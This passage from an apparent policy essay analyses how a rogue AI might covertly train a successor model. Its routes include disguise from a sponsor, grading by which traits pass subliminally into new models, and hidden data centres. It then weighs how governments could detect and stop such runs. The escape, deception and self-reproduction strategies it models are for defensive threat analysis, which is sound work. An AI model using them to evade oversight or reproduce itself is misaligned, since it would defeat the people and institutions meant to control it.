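More invented numbers can illustrate the choice between openness and disguise. Suppose an AI that declares itself can run all the tests it wants, so its method works with probability 0.6, but its wary sponsor leaves the successor alone with probability only 0.3. Its chance of full success is 0.18. In disguise, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, so its chance is 0.28 if nobody discovers it. If discovery always ruins the project, disguise is better when the chance of discovery is below about 36 percent.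 There is no good estimate of the real chance of discovery.

### When the sponsor does the training

An AI in the assistant's position may be able to shape a new model without touching the training code. Developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones, so a sponsor might use the AI's answers as training data or have it grade the new model's attempts. Monitors would then see only the sponsor's training run, which might be legal, and the AI would need no chips of its own.

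In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported, in *Subliminal Learning*, that training data can pass on a trait even if it appears to have nothing to do with that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love an animal such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
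3. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model often picks the teacher's animal. Cloud's team found this effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Students also picked up misaligned behaviour from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and written reasoning. The team didn't find the effect between models that had started training from different random weights.

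A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the student starts as a copy of the original model, and the teacher is that model plus a small change *d* in its weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the original's by *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix that describes how outputs respond to weights. One small step of training the student to match those outputs changes its weights by a positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The dot product of that change with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. This isn't guaranteed for a student that starts from different weights, because its *J* is different.

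Later experiments found that transfer is much stronger in some settings when the teacher and student share a base model, but that it can happen without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists and counted how many favored the teacher's preferred animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
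| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The difference was smaller when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed it to models up to about 17 times its size, which matters because a successor is supposed to be more capable than its teacher. But much of this transfer may depend on the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of one such test, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million.

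The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers, up from 8.9 percent, when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training. Without that instruction, it mentioned wolves in 12.9 percent. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues found it under full training in a very small model.

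Replications disagree even about the same family of models. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that some Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. It also reports that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made transfer 1.3 times stronger in Llama and 1.9 times stronger in Gemma, a Google model. This suggests that much of the signal travels through accidental features of the shared weights, so a person reading the data would have little chance of spotting it.

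A preference for wolves is very different from a plan to take over a laboratory. Askin and colleagues studied a trait closer to such a plan, a broad tendency to give harmful answers. They trained copies of a Llama model to give harmful answers in a narrow area, then used these as teachers to train fresh copies of the original model on harmless prompts. The original model gave harmful answers to 6.7 percent of test questions, and the teachers gave them to 83.3 percent on average.

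| How the student learned | Harmful answers after training on varied harmless prompts | Harmful answers after training on maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied the teacher's filtered answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matched the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The students that wrote their own answers are the most worrying case, because they were given no text by the teacher. In a similar test on another model, filtering out the student's harmful answers before each training step didn't help. A sponsor that uses a rogue AI only as a grader could therefore pass on some of the AI's behaviour to the model being trained, even after reading all the training data and finding nothing wrong.

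Getting a model to give harmful answers is still far from giving it particular goals. A rogue AI's successor would need to pursue the same outcomes in situations its training never covered, keep pursuing them as it became more capable, and perhaps favour one particular AI over all others. None of these experiments tested for that. Students mostly ended up with a weaker version of their teacher's trait, and the same methods removed the trait when the teacher was well behaved. Subliminal learning is better evidence that a sponsor could accidentally contaminate its own model than that an AI could deliberately reproduce itself.

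### When a sponsor is a second safeguard

A sponsor adds real protection against a rogue AI's goals if it suspects that the successor may serve someone else, it can test and retrain the successor, and the rogue AI has something to lose by failing. The sponsor could also start from a base model unrelated to the rogue AI and use a teacher it trusts for the last round of training. If Washington and Beijing exchange methods for testing advanced models, as Bessent expects, a government that had taken in a rogue AI by mistake would be more likely to notice.

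A cloud company that never looks at its customers' models puts almost no obstacle in the way of a rogue AI training a new model. A government that thinks the AI is its own obedient assistant may even help it, by starting the next model from the AI's weights and letting the AI grade that model's answers during training. An AI that expects to be shut down soon may go ahead with the training even if it hardly trusts its sponsor.

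Interference by the sponsor also does much less to protect other countries than to hinder the AI. A government that was willing to shelter a rogue AI ends up with a stronger model, which obeys the government if the interference works and has goals nobody chose if it only partly works. The rogue AI gets everything it wants in only one of the four outcomes in the example, but all four leave a new model on the sponsor's machines.

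## Finding and stopping a training run in a country that refuses inspection

Other governments would want to stop a rogue AI's training run before it produces a powerful new model for the AI or its sponsor. If the host country refuses inspection, they would have to find the site from outside, work out whose project it is, and act without the host's help.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have four main kinds of evidence, and only electricity records normally require the host's cooperation.

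| Evidence | Sites it can reveal | Can it identify a rogue AI's run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | About 10,000 H100s and up, if nobody hides the site | No |
| Electricity use | About 100,000 H100s and up, and some smaller sites, if the utility shares its records | No |
| Chip sales records | Any size in principle, but they name a buyer rather than a place | Only if the ownership makes no sense |
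| Spies, defectors and hacking | Any size, if there is a source | Yes, if the source is close enough to the project |

The figure for satellites comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which looked at cooling equipment, the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse in a photograph. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually has a row of large cooling towers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

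The 10-megawatt limit comes from one test of a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on 2,900 H100s needs about 4 megawatts, which is in that untested range but much closer to the sites the program missed. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may well do better.

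Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI's public search for large sites had located about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* tracks construction in the United States partly through air-quality, water and building permits, but a government hiding a site won't publish such records.

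Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a deliberately hidden site could go undetected, even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Infrared images could help find its waste heat, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that a well-hidden site with good security would be hard to detect with either images or inspections.

The extreme case is a data centre on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied one with 100,000 H100s. They found that its heat would probably be undetectable from above except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be much easier to detect, because few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. They think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as ordinary industry. The 2025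 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that some methods for detecting underground construction can't distinguish a data centre from anything else.

Electricity records have a similar problem, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A state can also avoid the records by generating power off the grid.

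Even a good detector of training would leave a long list of suspect sites. Suppose outsiders watch 400 large data centres, one of which is training a rogue AI's successor. A method that flags 95 percent of training runs of this kind and 10 percent of all other sites would flag about 41 sites, each with a little over a 2 percent chance of being the right one. Some of the other 40 might be training models for a bank or a university, so a more accurate detector of training wouldn't necessarily rule them out.

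### Following chips and people

Sales records can narrow the search. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would therefore have roughly a million chips. This is a very loose limit, since a million H100s could carry out nearly 350 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once.

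In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and better methods for training across many sites could make any single building less important. They assume a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, which is the right assumption here. But their method requires access to the chips before the state hides them, so it is much less effective against a state that already has a large unrecorded stock or makes its own.

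A data centre needs specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using the records of the companies that sell them. A customer that hid its chip purchases might not have hidden these purchases as carefully.

Outsiders need somebody inside the project or access to its computers to learn whose run it is. A large cluster needs people nearby. Teague and colleagues recount that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug, clean and reconnect parts by hand. A hidden site of that size would probably have staff on call day and night, any of whom might defect or talk.

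A technician who defects may know only that the building is full of AI chips. Only the few officials who deal with a rogue AI could report that it is in charge, and if it has deceived them, nobody at the site knows. Hacking might then be the best way to find out, since the training code, the test results and the messages between the AI and its helpers are all on computers, but a careful sponsor would keep those computers off the internet.

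### Whether detection comes in time

Finding a run is useful for stopping it only if enough time is left. Outsiders succeed if:

time to find the site + time to identify it and decide + time to act < time to prepare the site + length of the run

If a new frontier-scale site takes a year to build and its training run takes 100 days, outsiders have 465 days to find and stop it. A state that puts 2,900 chips into a building that already has power might need only 30 days to prepare, which leaves outsiders 130 days if the run is the same length. If they take 90 days to find a site, 60 to identify it and decide on a response, and 30 to act, they need 180 days in total. They would stop the first run about nine months before it was due to end, but would reach the second site 50 days after its run had finished.

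The chip-smuggling cases suggest that real investigations can be slower than this. In the Supermicro case, about ten months passed between the alleged shipments of spring 2025 and the charges in March 2026, which is long enough for three consecutive 100-day runs. The gap is longer for the diversions alleged in 2024. An intelligence agency can act on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs, so the comparison exaggerates the delay in that respect. But the investigators had an American company's records and defendants on American soil, and they would have neither in a country that refuses inspection.

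Secret nuclear sites are another comparison. Syria began building a reactor near al-Kibar in 2001, and the United States and Israel identified it only in 2007, the year Israel bombed it. Iran had been building its Fordow enrichment plant for two or three years when the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009. Outsiders eventually found both sites, so these cases may understate how long a well-hidden one can stay secret. But governments now have more and better satellites.

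If the risk of discovery stays constant, the chance that a site stays hidden throughout a project is 0.5^(T/M), where T is the project's length and M is the median time that such sites stay hidden.

| Median time a site stays hidden | One 100-day run finishes undiscovered | Ten runs in a row finish undiscovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 68% | 2% |
| 2 years | 91% | 39% |
| 5 years | 96% | 68% |

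A single training run will usually finish before outsiders find the site, even if they are very good at searching, but years of trials are much more likely to be discovered. The table leaves out the time needed to prepare the site, which gives outsiders longer to find it, and the time they need to decide and act, which gives the run longer to finish.

The deadline for stopping a run also comes before the last day of training, because a sponsor can move the latest saved copy of the model to another site. If outsiders destroy the first site on day 80 of a 100-day run, the remaining work takes 20 days on a replacement cluster of the same size, or 200 days on one a tenth as large. If they destroy it on day 20, the same-size replacement needs 80 days. Trying to catch runs in progress therefore works best against large new sites and long series of attempts, and worst against a short run on hardware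 already in place.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The most detailed plan for closing these gaps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its main rules on hardware are:

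1. Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
2. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
3. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
4. Members may demand challenge inspections, which are visits to sites they suspect.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the agreement's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Further training is probably the option that would suit a rogue AI best.

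At 40 percent utilisation, 290 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in 100 days, and 29 would reach the 10^23 limit. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unregistered, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and six months to reach 10^23. Three other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review would ban only runs above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

The agreement therefore forbids training runs far smaller than outsiders can see. A cluster of 29 chips is about 350 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. In member countries, chip tracking and resident inspectors would have to find the runs that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues believe the whole scheme would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

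MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies a weakness in MIRI's earlier rule. Many small groups of chips, each below the registration limit, could train one model together over the internet. The agreement already banned this, but it would have been hard to detect. MIRI now also counts memory, so a group of chips must be registered if its high-speed memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. According to MIRI's simulations, secretly training a frontier-scale model would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

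Such a network would have tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI thinks somebody would surely report it. This argument is convincing for a frontier-scale model, but a successor that needs a hundredth of the compute would need far fewer sites and people. The simulations also extrapolate from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

Challenge inspections bind only the countries that sign. For the rest, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the influence of the two superpowers. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, encouraged by offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions available if needed. Koopmanschap and Barten's review says the agreement also includes export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and limits on cloud services for countries outside it. Scher and colleagues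 think the coalition could "sufficiently suppress" any remaining AI development so that it poses no threat.

This would probably work against a small country that imports its chips, but it would not work if the state shielding the AI is one of the two leading countries, because the agreement depends on both of them.

If nearly every other country joined, the search would still be easier, since a rogue AI could hide only in the holdout countries or among chips that the coalition had missed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a similar American–Chinese scheme from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the world's 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 would be 330,000. A project that gathered them all could perform 10^27 FLOP in about three months.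 In *Additional research for Plan A*, the planners say that many of them had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

### Whose project is it?

If an intelligence agency finds a large unexplained cluster in a hostile country, the right response depends on whether the cluster belongs to the state, to an AI that has deceived the state, or to both as partners.

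| What is really happening | What outsiders might do | What goes wrong if they guess this and are mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state is training its own model | Negotiate as with any rival | A rogue AI finishes its successor in the meantime |
| The host doesn't know an AI is behind the run | Warn the government privately, with evidence | A knowing sponsor moves the project |
| The government is a sponsor | Threaten the ruler, then consider force | An innocent government protects the site out of anger or fear |
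| The state's own AI has secretly gone rogue | Persuade the government that its AI is deceiving it | The warning looks like a trick to make it give up a useful model |

RAND tested how officials might handle a related uncertainty in four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A total of 50 participants played the president's most senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had done it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and had spread around the world.

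Before the players knew who was responsible for the attack, they wanted responses that conflicted, because a government can't easily prepare to fight a country while asking for its help. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

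The organisers told the players the answer after a week of game time. Real officials might wait much longer or never find out, and a hidden training run leaves less to investigate than an attack does. A rogue AI might also forge evidence to make its project look like the state's, or to start a quarrel between two governments that were close to finding it.

The exercise can't show what a government would do. Each session lasted two hours, about two thirds of the participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, and nobody with Chinese interests at stake represented China. But the conflict between the responses doesn't depend on who took part.

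Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A government that suspects a training run could similarly stop new chips from reaching the site, secure its own laboratories, and ask other governments what they know. These steps are worth taking early because they do little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

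### Warnings and sanctions

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses to a hostile AI into three classes by severity. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the AI compute, and the most severe includes shutting down power and production even if this causes catastrophic harm. Gruetzemacher notes that acting against an AI established in several countries requires either coordinating internationally or violating other states' sovereignty.

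A private warning is the easiest response, and the best one if the host country doesn't know what it is hosting. The host can send its own police, so no one else has to identify the right building and get into it. But the warning has to convince a suspicious government without exposing its source. It could also reach the AI if the AI reads the officials' messages or advises them. Delivering the warning face to face would reduce that risk.

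The governments would also need to agree on what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. Without one, the host country can call the evidence inconclusive and let the training run continue while the two sides argue.

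Sanctions are slower. Cutting off new chips limits only later training runs, although a lack of spare parts might wear a cluster down over several years of trials. Financial sanctions work by making a policy more expensive until the government gives it up, which rarely happens within 100 days.

It is therefore better to threaten sanctions before a government accepts an AI's offer. If a ruler expects every major economy to cut off a country that shelters a rogue AI, the offer looks worse. The threat works only on a ruler who knows that the AI is rogue and expects others to find out. The second condition depends on other countries' ability to detect the AI, which is difficult.

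### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that wants to stop a run already under way may have to break something. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rival states should, and probably will, threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has four steps:

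1. A state that builds and controls a far superior AI could dominate the others.
2. A state that builds one and loses control of it endangers everyone.
3. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop such a project in either case, by anything from secretly degrading the training run to bombing the data centre.
4. Because each state expects this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

The second step covers a rogue AI's successor. The third has a practical advantage, because outsiders who want the run stopped either way don't have to determine whose project it is. They still need to know that the run is dangerous enough to attack.

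Data centres are vulnerable to physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). An attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, without destroying the chips. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that relatively cheap attacks could put leading American sites out of action for months. A state can build underground or add air defences, but Brookings doubts that these reliably stop a sustained drone attack.

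Critics often object that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while sabotage has to come before the danger appears and depends on intelligence about what a computer is doing. If the red line is vague, a state may cross it by accident, or attack a rival that hasn't crossed it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves class setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution. They recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, openness about what data centres are doing, and building them far from cities, but a country that refuses inspection has already rejected the openness.

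The threat of sabotage is also a weaker deterrent against small projects. Chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $145 million at the smuggler's price. If a government values a finished successor at $10 billion and risks only the hardware, the attempt is worthwhile even if saboteurs destroy 98 out of 100 such sites. At the same price per chip, a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would need about $19 billion of hardware, which is more than the successor is worth to the government, so it should not try even if it expects no interference. Sabotage could still stop a small run, but outsiders would have to threaten more than the destruction of the site to deter a government from starting one.

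Making more serious threats against a strong state is dangerous. Israel could bomb the reactor at al-Kibar without starting a war partly because Syria was much weaker. An attack on a data centre in Russia or China could lead to retaliation against American ones, or something worse. The attacker might try to avoid this by acting secretly. Teague and colleagues cite the 2022 explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines as evidence that it can be hard to establish who carried out an attack. But a state that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, may blame the wrong country and won't learn what it has to stop doing.

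Software is also easier to restore after an attack than a reactor is. Syria would have needed years to rebuild what the al-Kibar strike destroyed. A strike on a data centre destroys chips, but copies of the AI and its half-trained successor may survive elsewhere. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies of itself that restart when the pressure eases. After a strike, outsiders would have to keep watching for a second site, which may be smaller and better hidden.

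Sabotage is therefore most likely to work against a large site that took a long time to build, in a country that can't easily retaliate. It could delay a training run there by months or years. Against a few thousand chips in a nuclear-armed state, the delay may not justify the risk of war unless outsiders are very sure what is running there.

### Measures against the whole network

If a rogue AI had spread so widely that destroying individual sites no longer helped, governments might consider measures that affect everyone. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three for RAND, chosen because one government could in principle carry them out alone and quickly. He assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that he found none of them reliable, and that all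 three carry great uncertainty, severe practical obstacles and catastrophic side effects.

| Measure | How it is meant to work | What it would do to a training run in one protected building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | A nuclear explosion far above the ground produces a pulse that damages electronics | Might damage the site or its power supply, unless the state has shielded them |
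| Global internet shutdown | Cuts the AI's copies off from one another and from their targets | Little, because the chips communicate over the building's own network |
| Specialised "tool" AI | A narrower AI hunts the rogue one through computer networks | Little, unless it can get into a network the sponsor has isolated |

(The last column applies his options to a case they weren't designed for.)

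The pulse would be the most likely of the three to stop the run, but by far the worst to use. It would damage hospitals, water systems and power grids over a huge area, and a nuclear-armed sponsor might mistake the explosion for the start of a nuclear war.

An internet shutdown would hurt the rest of the world more than the sponsor's data centre. It might stop the AI from moving a finished successor abroad, but only while the shutdown lasted, and it would also cut off the investigators trying to find the site.

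A tool AI would do the least damage if it worked, but it would have to be good enough at hacking to defeat a capable rogue AI on computers that a state is defending. A government would also have to trust it not to become dangerous itself. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking through how they would work. Governments that failed to stop the run earlier would have no dependable measure of this kind.
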